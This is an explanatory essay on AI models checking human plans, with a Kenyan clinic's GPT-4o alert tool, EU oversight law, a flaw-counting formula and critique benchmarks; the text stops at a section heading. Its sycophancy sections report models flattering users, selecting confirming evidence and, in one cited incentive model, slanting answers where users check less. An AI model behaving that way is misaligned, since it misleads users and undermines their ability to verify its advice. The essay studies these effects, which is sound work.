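# Can AI Models Reliably Check Human Plans When a Human Makes the Final Decision?

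## What it means for an AI to check a human plan

In an advisory check, the reviewer can warn a person about a plan but cannot block it, because a human makes the final decision. Doctors, analysts, managers and programmers now ask AI models to check their treatment plans, forecasts, budgets and code. Most of these models are large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text that answer requests in ordinary language. The model writes a critique, which describes what is wrong with the draft or missing from it, and the person decides whether to change the draft. This process may improve the decision, or it may only make the person more confident.

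Three other arrangements resemble an advisory check, but findings about them may not apply to it. An AI can write the plan for a person to edit, in which case ideas missing from the AI's draft may never come up. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician interviewed in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), suggests that models could draft clinicians' notes in this way. An AI can also decide by itself, as when a bank's software declines a card payment without an employee reviewing the case. Or a human can check an AI's work, as when a programmer reviews code a model wrote. In an advisory check, the person has already done some thinking before the AI comments, so the plan includes what that person knows, but the person may also have grown attached to it.

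These distinctions are less clear in practice. When an advisory check produces a warning, the person has to judge whether it is right, so the human is also checking the AI. A check can also interrupt someone and still be advisory, as when a doctor must acknowledge a pop-up before going on but can keep her plan. If the software blocked her from saving the prescription, it would be making a decision.

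### One clinic visit, link by link

A 4-month-old boy came to a clinic in Nairobi with a fever and a stuffy nose. He was seen by Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, who has shorter training than a doctor and sees patients on her own. She thought he had a cold. Then a yellow alert appeared on her screen with a prompt to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope and heard a whoosh. A specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect and started treatment. Njeri told Michigan Public that on any other day she would have missed the defect and the child would have gone home.

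The alert came from AI Consult, a tool that the clinic network Penda Health runs using OpenAI's GPT-4o. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Each time a clinician finishes a key field in the electronic record and moves on, the software sends the model the notes so far, local guidelines and sample verdicts. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider. Green shows as a tick and means no concerns. Yellow shows as a bell, which the clinician may leave unopened. Red is a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge.

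The alert helped the boy only because several things happened, each depending on the one before. Njeri's plan had a flaw, the model noticed it, and the message pointed her to the heart. She understood the warning and acted on it, and her new plan, a referral, was better than the old one. The specialist's diagnosis confirms that the flaw was real. But this is the clinician's own account of a visit that went well, and one case can't show how often all of this happens. Other visits at the same clinics show where the process fails.

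The model can miss the flaw in a plan. Among the safety reports that Penda's staff filed, Korom and colleagues found three in which the tool failed to suggest a safer course: a child with a misdiagnosed peptic ulcer, a drug unsuitable for the first three months of pregnancy, and an overlooked positive test for the stomach bacterium *H. pylori*. In three other reports, no alert could have helped because the notes lacked the necessary detail or the patient left early. The model has only the record to work from. The boy's alert depended on a heart rate that somebody had entered, and Penda's designers made missing vital signs a trigger for a red alert because diagnosis depends heavily on them. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably catch more, but they wouldn't help when nobody opens the alert.

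A model may also notice the flaw but describe it so mildly that the reader passes over it. This can happen because the model tends to agree with the user or because its designers chose to soften its warnings. In early tests, the tool raised red alerts whenever parts of the patient's history were missing. The objections were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed how clinicians worked too much, so Penda loosened the threshold. Milder alerts can make real errors easier to miss. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the notes, without knowing about the tool, found treatment errors in 54% of visits where its final verdict on the treatment was yellow, the same grade as Njeri's alert.

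A warning that seems to have been ignored may never have been shown, or the clinician may have left it unread, read it too late, or read and rejected it. In one of Penda's safety reports, red alerts recommended giving oxygen to an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen saturation, and reassessing the infant's breathing. The infant died. Nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen the alerts, because in its first weeks the software did not display them reliably or record acknowledgements. Better software can fix those problems, but it cannot determine whether a clinician was right to reject an alert. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) also attributes early neglect to clinicians not yet knowing how much a red alert mattered. Penda first tried running the model only when a patient moved on to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had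 often explained the next steps to the patient and was uncomfortable taking them back.

A person can also follow a warning that is wrong. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations that used an earlier version of the tool, which clinicians called up with a button. The physicians judged that 115 of the responses contained actively harmful advice. Clinicians had followed that advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, though follow-up found no patient who was harmed as a result. Some of the tool's other errors came from missing local knowledge. It flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, which is normal at Nairobi's altitude, and it interpreted "FGC", shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. Any clinician would catch the second mistake at once,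 but they could much more easily accept an unsuitable drug, which was the most common kind of harmful advice in the review.

Finally, the check can fail when the model misses an error, the screen shows green, and the clinician stops looking. This failure leaves almost no trace. Penda's first design had no green tick, and clinicians sat waiting in case an alert was coming. The designers added the tick so that clinicians could move on, which is why a wrong one is dangerous. The reviewing physicians found errors in 20.5% of diagnoses and 33.6% of treatments where the final verdict was green. These figures include visits where the tool ran silently for comparison, so they show how often errors were present despite a green verdict, but not whether the verdict made clinicians search less. They are also rough, because two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained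 an error. Still, Njeri describes the tool partly as reassurance, like a superior who tells her she is doing okay.

Even when every link holds, a better plan may not produce a better result. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at the same clinics. Experts rated the AI-assisted clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans more highly, but treatment failures did not drop significantly. Only about 2% of patients in each group had treatment failures, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Studies of advisory checks may reach different conclusions depending on whether they measure plans or outcomes.

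### The terms of art

Researchers have names for most of these events. The examples in the table are invented, and most are variations on the boy's visit.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uptake | The share of the AI's warnings or suggestions that lead the person to change the plan | Clinicians who change their plans after 30 of 100 alerts have an uptake of 30%. |
| Override | A human decision that goes against the AI's recommendation or warning | The clinician reads the heart alert and sends the boy home anyway. |
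| False alarm | A warning about a plan that was sound | The alert fires for a healthy baby whose heart is racing because he has been crying. |
| Over-reliance | Following the AI when it is wrong | The clinician prescribes an unsuitable drug because the model proposed it. |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting the AI when it is right | The clinician dismisses the heart alert and never hears the murmur. |
| Automation bias | Favouring a machine's suggestion over other evidence | The clinician hears a murmur but drops the matter because the screen is green. |
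| Algorithm aversion | Distrusting a machine after seeing it err | After one absurd alert, the clinician stops opening the yellow bell. |
| Sycophancy | A model's tendency to agree with, flatter or argue for what the user already favours | The clinician types "just a cold" and the model praises the diagnosis. |
| Cognitive forcing | A design that makes people think for themselves before or while they see the AI's view | The software asks for the clinician's own diagnosis before it shows an alert. |
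| Augmentation | Human and AI together do better than the human alone | A clinician finds 60 of 100 heart defects alone and 70 with the AI. |
| Synergy | Human and AI together do better than the better of the two alone | The clinician alone finds 60, the AI alone 75, and the pair 85. |

A person who overrides an AI's warning may be right to do so. One Penda clinician complained that the tool gave a red alert for injected drugs even when the notes recorded that the patient vomited everything. Overriding that alert would be good medical practice. Over-reliance and under-reliance depend on who was right, so nobody can identify them from a log of overrides without knowing the correct answer. Automation bias and algorithm aversion are tendencies that can produce those errors, and the same person may show both in one week.

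A check can produce augmentation without synergy. Suppose the clinician finds 60 defects alone, the AI finds 75 alone, and the two together find 70. The check has helped the clinician, which is augmentation, but there is no synergy because the pair finds fewer defects than the AI alone. On accuracy alone, the clinic would do better to let the AI decide.

### Why the human keeps the last word

Accuracy is rarely the only consideration. A patient, a client or a court can hold a person accountable for a decision in ways they can't hold a model accountable. People also have information that the model lacks, such as which drugs the pharmacy stocks or what a family will agree to. In the boy's case, the alert could only point to the heart, and Njeri had to listen to it to find the murmur.

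The human's final say is also used as a safety argument. Korom and colleagues report that Penda's leaders felt confident enough to pilot the tool partly because clinicians would make every final decision. That argument depends on how well clinicians can reject bad advice. With the earlier version, more than half of the harmful recommendations ended up in the final notes, at least in part.

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act's high-risk category includes AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring. Asking a chatbot to review a business plan would normally fall outside it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to "disregard, override or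 reverse" the output in any particular situation. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system provides recommendations for human decisions. A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

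None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then will come under it only if their design changes significantly. The rules were postponed partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published.

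Awareness of automation bias is a weak defence against it. A clinician who sees six patients an hour may know all about the bias and still trust the AI's approval. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does too little about design and working conditions, which also cause the bias. Article 14 has no matching clause on the opposite error, rejecting a sound warning. Enforcement is also uncertain. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there are still no clear standards for judging whether oversight is effective or whether an overseer has recognised automation bias.

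### What a check might do to a decision

The hope is that people use an AI's check to repair flawed plans and keep sound ones. But the check may instead make people more confident in plans they barely change, so that a flawed plan goes ahead with the AI's approval. People may also ignore the check, in which case it interrupts them without changing their plans or their confidence. Or they may keep the formal right to refuse but defer to the AI whenever it flags a problem, which makes their decisions about as good as the AI's advice. Organisations can encourage this deference without changing anyone's formal powers. Penda, for example, told each clinician how often they left a red alert unresolved and how they ranked against their colleagues.

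To tell these apart, a researcher needs the plan before the check, the AI's verdict, the plan afterwards and an independent judgement of which plan was right. Counting changed plans is not enough, because a clinician who simply obeys the AI and one whose mistake it corrects both change their plans. Detecting reassurance also requires a measure of the clinician's confidence.

Clinicians in the same clinic can leave most notes unchanged after an AI's advice and still accept some harmful advice. In 62% of the 1,469 consultations with Penda's earlier tool, clinicians changed nothing in response to the AI. Many of those notes needed no change, since the reviewers had no safety concern about 63% of the original notes. But when the advice was harmful, clinicians took up at least part of it in 67 of 115 cases.

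## What theory says an advisory check can achieve

An advisory check leaves fewer flawed plans only if it leads people to fix more flaws than it leads them to overlook or introduce. A short formula for this net effect shows that even a check by an accurate model can leave more flawed plans.

### Counting the flawed plans

The formula needs seven quantities. The values in the table are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
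|---|---|---|
| P | Share of plans that are flawed before review | 0.1 |
| s | Share of flawed plans that the AI warns about (its detection rate) | 0.8 |
| h | Share of correct warnings that lead the person to fix the flaw (uptake of true warnings) | 0.6 or 0.4 |
| r | Share of flaws that the person still catches after the AI has passed the plan | 0.1 |
| f | Share of sound plans that the AI flags (its false-alarm rate) | 0.1 |
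| g | Share of those falsely flagged plans that the person then spoils | 0.1 |
| u | Share of flaws that the person would catch with no AI | 0.3 |

With the check, the share of plans still flawed at the end is:

P[1 − s·h − (1 − s)·r] + (1 − P)·f·g

With no AI, it is:

P(1 − u)

In the first expression, s·h is the share of flaws that the AI finds and the person fixes, and (1 − s)·r is the share that the AI misses but the person catches. All other flaws remain. The last term adds the sound plans that became flawed because the person acted on a false alarm.

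Suppose a firm has 1,000 plans, of which 100 are flawed. The AI flags 80 of the flawed plans and 90 of the 900 sound ones, so only 80 of its 170 warnings (47%) are correct. If people act on 60% of the correct warnings, they fix 48 flawed plans. They also catch 2 of the 20 that the AI missed, which leaves 50. False alarms lead them to spoil 9 sound plans, so the firm ends up with 59 flawed plans, compared with 70 if it had not used the AI. If people act on only 40% of the correct warnings, the total is 75, which is worse than not using the AI.

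Setting the two expressions equal gives the uptake at which the check breaks even:

h = [u − (1 − s)·r + f·g·(1 − P)/P] / s

Here the break-even uptake is about 46%. Warnings must recover most of the flaws that people would have caught alone before the check adds anything. At 40% uptake, people fix 34 flawed plans, four more than they would alone, but the nine spoiled plans outweigh that gain.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a flaw stays in the plan once the person dismisses a warning about it. Some people will dismiss a warning and then find the problem themselves. If they caught 10% of the flaws whose warnings they dismissed, 40% uptake would leave about 70 flawed plans, the same as with no AI. If they caught 30%, as they do unaided, it would leave about 61. Low uptake is therefore much more harmful when people who dismiss a warning also stop looking for the flaw.

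The formula also assumes that a plan has at most one flaw, that heeding a correct warning repairs the plan completely, and that people working alone never spoil a sound plan. It ignores the time that reviewing takes. It counts all flaws equally, whereas a hospital would accept many pointless alerts to prevent one fatal dose.

### Why rare flaws make most warnings false

Now suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 plans are flawed, and the AI is as good as before at telling flawed plans from sound ones. It correctly flags 8 plans and wrongly flags 99, because there are now far more sound plans. About 7% of its warnings are right. Even if people heed every correct warning, roughly 12 flawed plans remain, compared with 7 without the AI, because false alarms lead people to spoil nearly 10 sound ones. For half of its warnings to be right, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.8%.

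This also affects how people use the check. A user would have to read about 13 warnings to find one real flaw. If each warning takes three minutes to investigate, that is about 40 minutes per flaw, and a busy person may reasonably start skimming. But they can't skip only the false warnings, because they have to investigate a warning to know whether it is false. A check can therefore start above its break-even point and fall below it as people learn how rarely its warnings are right.

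Designers can respond by making the AI warn less often, as Penda did when it loosened its threshold for red alerts. This lowers both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, but it may still leave fewer flawed plans if people act on more of the warnings. Suppose that in the original batch with 100 flawed plans, the AI now finds 60 of them and flags only 18 sound plans, so about 77% of its warnings are right. If uptake stays at 60%, about 62 flawed plans remain, slightly more than the 59 before. If uptake rises to 80% because the warnings are more credible, only about 50 remain. Ordering staff to follow the warnings is a worse way to raise uptake, because people who obey without judging will also obey the false alarms, which raises g.

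### How people weigh an AI's judgement

Uptake depends on how people combine the AI's judgement with their own. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky offer a way to measure this without modelling how people think. They study yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. The AI gives a calibrated probability, x, that the answer is yes, so 70% of the statements it rates at 70% are true. They then estimate V(x), the chance that a person who sees x gets the answer right.

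V is called a sufficient statistic because it already reflects people's knowledge, biases and effort, so a designer who knows V needs no other facts about them. To predict accuracy when people see every probability, the designer averages V(x) over how often the AI gives each x. For a cruder display, such as three colours, the designer replaces each probability with the average for its colour and uses V at those three points. A natural benchmark is the accuracy of someone who copies the AI, which is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. A perfectly rational person never does worse than that, because copying is always an option.

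The method assumes that only the probability matters. Wording must have no effect, and people must be as accurate when told that the AI's estimate is 70% as when told that it is equally likely to be 50% or 90%. This is plausible for scores and colours, but much less so for a written critique, where the explanation itself may change someone's mind.

In July 2024, Agarwal and colleagues had 1,501 online participants each judge 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia. Participants saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o and a link to a Google search beside each statement. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance at a further $20. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. When the AI's probability was 50%, they were right 62% of the time, so they clearly had or found information that the probability didn't reflect. But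 when it was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had copied the AI.

People therefore under-responded to the AI when it was most informative, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, whereas correcting distrust of the AI would add only 0.1 points. In their earlier study, professional radiologists gave the AI too little weight but were not overconfident, so the remedy may differ between amateurs and experts.

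Participants also worked less when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it rated 50% likely to be true. The loss of effort did limited damage here. In a second experiment, showing people the AI's probabilities barely changed the quality of their own information overall. But on statements the AI confidently rated as false, their own information would have led them to the right answer 2.7 percentage points less often.

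That second experiment, in September 2024, tested the predictions on new participants. Without AI, participants were right 68.9% of the time. Seeing the AI's probability raised this to 72.3%, and a three-level version, much like Penda's traffic lights, did equally well at 72.5%. This is augmentation without synergy, since the AI alone would have scored 73.3%. The best arrangement reached 74.9% by letting the AI decide the cases where it was confident and giving people the rest, but an advisory check rules this out because a human makes every final decision.

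Someone who is overconfident in a plan will dismiss correct warnings about it, which lowers h in the formula. In the example with 100 flawed plans, each ten-point drop in h leaves eight more unrepaired. A clean verdict is a confident message that there is nothing to find, so it reduces effort, which lowers r. This does more harm when the checker is weak. If r falls from 30% to 10%, 4 more plans go unrepaired when the AI detects 80% of flaws, but 12 more when it detects 40%. A person who puts in less effort may also find it harder to tell a correct warning from a false alarm.

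The comparison with plan review is imperfect. The participants saw the AI's estimate before they looked into the statement, while someone who submits a draft for checking has already thought it through and may be harder to persuade. The participants also had no stake in whether a statement from Wikipedia was true.

Even a perfect checker, with s = 1 and f = 0, would leave 40 of the 100 flawed plans unrepaired at 60% uptake. Agarwal and colleagues find a similar limit for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. With web search, it judged 86.4% of statements correctly by itself, but they predict that people who saw its probabilities and made the final decision would judge 83.0% correctly. The same calculation for GPT-4o put people who saw its probabilities slightly ahead of the AI alone, at 74.1% against 73.3%. The prediction for the newer model relies on how people behaved in 2024, and people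 may have since learned to defer more. If they haven't, giving humans the final say reduces accuracy more as models improve.

### When the checker shares the person's blind spots

A checker is most useful when it finds flaws the person would have missed. Suppose a plan has 100 flaws, and the AI and the person can each find 30 of them. If their errors are unrelated, about 21 of the AI's 30 finds will be new to the person. If they find the same 30, the AI adds nothing, and its false alarms still do harm. The AI's detection rate is 30% either way, so a test of the model alone can't distinguish the two cases.

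Shared blind spots also make the other quantities in the formula harder to interpret. Once the AI has passed a plan, any remaining flaw is likely to be hard for people to spot too. The person's catch rate after a clean verdict, r, can be low even if they search as hard as ever, so a low r doesn't prove complacency. High uptake can also mislead, because people may readily accept warnings about flaws they were about to notice. In the main example, 60% uptake means 48 repairs, but the person might have made as many as 30 of these without the AI.

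Blind spots can come from missing information as well as from reasoning, as when Penda's model had only the clinician's notes. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI's assessments overlapped little with those of people working without it. The correlation was 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones. People did find the statements on which the AI was confident slightly easier. Agarwal and colleagues note that participants and GPT-4o may have had different information, since only the participants could search the web. A model that reads the same search results as the person might be more accurate but add less that is new.

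### Learning from an adviser who flatters

Sycophancy might seem to make a check worthless, but a listener who expects flattery can allow for it. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, set out a simple model of how. The AI has an honest estimate and shifts it towards what the user favours. The user knows roughly how large the shift tends to be and subtracts it. Her final estimate is a weighted average:

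(1 − w) × her own estimate + w × (the AI's message − the flattery she expects)

Suppose a café owner who wants to open a second branch expects 600 customers a day. The AI estimates 400 but reports 500 to please her. She knows from experience that it adds 100, so she subtracts 100 and recovers the 400. If she trusts the AI as much as herself, she averages 400 with her own 600 and settles on 500. Had she taken the report at face value, she would have settled on 550.

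The weight w depends on three kinds of uncertainty, which the model expresses as variances:

w = (variance of her own estimate) / (variance of her own estimate + variance of the AI's error + variance of the flattery)

If the flattery is always the same and the other two variances are equal, w is one half. If the flattery has the same variance as each of them, w falls to one third, and the owner would settle on about 533 after the same report of 500. Unpredictable flattery doesn't mislead her on average, but it makes the advice less useful. In the model, two people who lean in opposite directions end up closer together after consulting the AI, as participants did in the experiment that Conlon and Schwardmann built the model to explain.

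The correction fails when the AI flatters more than the user expects. If the AI adds 450 customers to its honest estimate of 400, the owner hears 850, subtracts the 100 she expects it to have added, and settles on 675. The advice has made her more optimistic, even though the AI's honest estimate was below her own.

An advisory check fails completely for someone who doesn't suspect flattery. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) considers a person who tells a chatbot her hunch and asks for evidence. The chatbot picks an example that would be likely if the hunch were true, and she updates her beliefs as if the example were a fair sample of the world. Across many such people, average belief in each hypothesis does not move, because the examples only reproduce what people already believed. But each person grows more certain as she sees one fitting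 example after another.

They tested this on 557 people who had to guess the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, which was that all three are even. Only 5.9% of those using an unmodified chatbot based on GPT-5.1 found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw randomly chosen examples. The unmodified chatbot also inflated people's confidence about as much as one told to give examples that fitted their guesses. More people dropped out of the group shown random examples, but too few to explain so large a gap. Selective evidence can therefore mislead people even without praise, although guessing a number rule is very different from reviewing a plan in a familiar field.

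Knowing that a chatbot may flatter them makes users less likely to be misled, but does not remove the risk. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated perfectly rational users who suspected that the chatbot might flatter them but did not know how often. In each of 100 rounds, the user stated an opinion on a yes-or-no question, and the chatbot either reported a fact at random or chose a response to support that opinion. Most of these users discounted the chatbot's responses sensibly, but when it flattered in 10% to 50% of them, more users became 99% sure of a falsehood than with an impartial chatbot. Above that range, the flattery was easier to detect and the risk declined. Restricting the chatbot to true facts did not remove the risk for these wary users, because it could still choose which facts to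 mention, and selective facts are harder to detect than invented ones.

Conlon and Schwardmann's result is compatible with that of Chandra and colleagues, because the first describes what happens on average after a single piece of advice and the second describes the unlucky minority after many rounds. The first fits someone who has a plan checked once better than it fits someone who keeps revising and resubmitting the plan until the AI approves, whose situation is closer to the second.

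A known bias is harder to correct when a check returns a verdict instead of a number. The café owner can subtract 100 from 500, but she can't subtract anything from "looks good". Suppose that flattery halves the AI's detection rate in the main example, from 80% to 40%, and also halves its false alarms. The share of approved plans that are flawed then rises from 2.4% to 6.6%. A reader who knows this can trust the approval less and search harder, but she can't recover the warnings the AI failed to give, so she doesn't know where to look.

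The size of the flattery may also depend on how people check. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model a company that wants its AI to look as reliable on every topic as it is on the ones it advertises. A more reliable source relies less on what the user already believes, so its answers tend to be further from that belief. If users check all answers equally often, the company's best policy is therefore to exaggerate, the opposite of flattery. But if users mostly check the answers that surprise them, answers close to their own view get checked less, and the best policy may be to move towards that view. In one numerical example, when users check a quarter of all answers, the company exaggerates by about 19%. When the chance of a check instead rises from zero towards a quarter as answers become more surprising, the company shifts about 85% of answers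 towards what the user believes.

Cheng and Reshidi's argument is about incentives, and they offer no evidence that any company designs its models this way. Still, the pattern of checking is familiar, since someone who has just finished a plan will naturally examine a warning more closely than an approval. If the slant depends on how reliable the model is on each topic, as it does in their analysis, then people who learn how much to discount its reports on one kind of question will discount them by the wrong amount on another. Cheng and Reshidi also prove that no pattern of checking makes it optimal for the company to have its model report truthfully, so more checking does not remove the problem.

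### The values that theory cannot supply

Whether a check helps depends on the values put into the formula. At 40% uptake, the check in the main example left 75 flawed plans and did harm. If its false-alarm rate were 2% instead of 10%, it would leave about 68 and help slightly.

All seven values must be estimated from data, and several are hard to measure. Measuring P, s and f requires establishing which plans were flawed, and Penda's reviewing physicians often disagreed about that. Measuring u requires a comparison group that works without the AI. Measuring r requires looking for flaws in plans that both the AI and the person have passed, which few organisations have a reason to reopen.

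## Tests of whether models find the flaws in plans

Researchers can estimate two of the formula's seven values, the AI's detection rate and its false-alarm rate, without involving the person whose plan it is. They give the model plans and compare its verdicts with the right answers, which are difficult to get. To test whether a model can find an error, researchers use plans with a known mistake, often one they planted. To test whether it can judge which of two plans is better, they usually ask experts. To test whether it can foresee how a plan will fail, they have to carry the plan out or simulate it.

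A model may be good at one of these tasks and poor at another. For example, it could catch every arithmetic error in the café owner's budget without noticing that hardly anyone walks down the street she has chosen.

### Finding a known error

Researchers have long used planted errors to test models. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code into which contractors had inserted bugs (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported some that didn't exist. That model is long obsolete, but the method remains useful because whoever plants an error knows where it is. However, a planted error may be easier to spot than one made by somebody who believed in the plan.

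In *A Plan-Tracing Interface for AI-Supported Algorithm Planning*, Jain, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a model on mistakes that students made themselves. Twenty students planned a program for a puzzle called Jump Game, in which each number in a row gives the longest jump allowed from that spot. The program has to work out whether a player can get from the first number to the last. Before writing any code, the students could send their plan to GPT-4o, which was supposed to point to the first wrong step and explain the problem without giving the solution.

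Half of the students also worked through an example by hand, and the model received this work, but it brought no visible benefit. The model correctly located the first wrong step in 74% of these students' submissions and 80% of the others', a difference that was not statistically significant. Its explanations averaged 0.66 for the first group and 0.69 for the second, on a scale from 0 (wrong) to 1 (correct and informative enough to support a revision). These ratings are rough, since the two raters agreed on only 67% of the feedback they both scored.

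The results are close to the 80% detection rate in the worked example, but GPT-4o had a large advantage because the tool gave it a correct solution to compare with the student's plan. Nobody reviewing a business decision has such a solution. A newer model would probably find more of the students' errors, but it would still lack a correct solution in most real checks. To make the comparison possible, the tool also limited students to a fixed set of variables, and some felt that this pushed them away from the approach they had in mind.

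Some students also found the model inconsistent. One changed the second line of a plan, and the model flagged the first line, which it had previously accepted. Others rewrote a step and got the same criticism. The tool generated each review without a record of earlier versions, so students couldn't tell whether they had introduced a new mistake or the model had changed its verdict.

### Judging which of two plans is better

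Many plans have no single wrong step but may still not be worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this kind of judgement on proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. The model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who reported strong confidence had scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

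A model's score is the share of pairs in which it prefers the same proposal as that researcher, so guessing would give about 50%. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, while Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would score 77%. The margin of error is about ten points either way, so Fable 5's lead over guessing is narrow, and the other models' scores could not be distinguished from guessing. Fable 5's score rose with more reasoning, from 48% at the lowest effort setting to 60% at the highest. It scored 58% when it had to score each proposal separately, which is closer to an advisory check because people usually submit one plan.

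Two of the models that scored near chance, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were among the best at the time on general tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. A model can therefore do well on such tests without being a good judge of plans.

The models scored low partly because they often focused on how well each proposal answered its question, though the instructions told both researchers and models not to. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised models' agreement on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Similarly, when someone submits a plan along with its brief, a model may confirm that the plan fits the brief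 without noticing that the brief itself is wrong.

Agreement with experts shows whether a model could stand in for an experienced colleague's opinion, but not whether that opinion is right, because the test does not involve carrying out the proposals. Before the discussions, and with no filtering for confidence, the experts agreed with each other only 53% of the time. The 92 pairs are therefore the clearer cases, and the test can't show how well a model would judge plans that experts disagree about.

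Baig and colleagues also recorded the researchers' discussions to find out why they disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, an error that a careful model could help with. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about things like how well a technique would work, and 21% from different views of how much importance, feasibility and novelty should count. If a model agrees with the minority on such questions, the test marks it wrong even if later research would prove it right.

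The human score of 77% is uncertain. It comes from comparing scores that different researchers gave to the two proposals in each pair. The more usual method, which uses only pairs that another researcher scored in full, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* calculated that the experts had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 could not search the web. The experts and Fable 5 might both have judged better with more time and information.

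### Foreseeing how a plan will fail

A simulation can replace expert opinion when the rules of the setting are known. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses a simulated kitchen with 77 possible actions and 262 objects. Six models wrote step-by-step plans for 100 dishes, and a program carried out each plan and recorded what went wrong. Some steps failed immediately, such as when the simulated cook tried to pick up an egg while holding a bowl. Others caused what Lu and colleagues call latent failures, which do not stop the plan but spoil the result. For example, the cook cuts raw chicken on a board and then uses the same unwashed board for salad. Review matters most for latent failures, because nothing alerts the cook to them while the plan is under way.

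Lu and colleagues then tried two kinds of check. In a full review, the model checked its finished draft against a list that included food safety, appliances and missing steps, then rewrote the plan. In a step-by-step check, the model predicted the effects of each action before adding it to the plan. The table shows how many plans out of 100 had at least one failure.

| Model | Type of failure | No check | Full review | Step-by-step check |
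|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Any | 87 | 65 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 | Latent | 56 | 14 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Any | 89 | 56 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Latent | 29 | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Any | 83 | 73 | 76 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Latent | 32 | 29 | 24 |

More than half of the plans still failed after a full review, even with the two models that gained most from it. This failure rate overstates the problem for human plans, because many of the immediate failures were mistakes a human cook would avoid without thinking, such as reaching for an object with full hands. The number of GPT-5.4's plans with latent failures fell from 56 to 14, but all 14 contained at least one failure that no later step could undo.

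Reviewing helped weaker models much less. Llama 3.3 70B still had failures in 99 of its 100 plans. Fewer of Gemini 3 Flash's plans were flawed after the review, but its average number of failures per plan rose from 2.47 to 3.01, so its revisions seem to have introduced new errors.

The instructions also affected which failures the model avoided. When Lu and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 only to track where objects were and what state they were in, immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan, but latent failures stayed at about 1.1. When they asked it only to check for hazards, latent failures halved and immediate ones barely changed. A person who just asks "is this plan OK?" leaves the model to decide which kinds of problem to look for.

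These models were reviewing their own plans, so they may have missed the same problems twice, and they might do better on a plan somebody else wrote. But the kitchen has fixed rules, whereas a real plan often depends on how customers, patients or suppliers will behave. The test also combines finding a flaw with fixing it, so a model that noticed the dirty board but rewrote the steps badly would still fail.

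To test foresight outside a simulation, researchers need outcomes that the model can't have read about. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test, Bio-Probe, that uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model receives a hypothesis and the background to an experiment, and estimates the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis. This resembles checking a research plan before anyone commits to it, and the right answer comes from a laboratory rather than a panel's judgment. But chance alone could shift a score based on 21 yes-or-no answers by about 20 percentage points either way.

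### The average and the worst case

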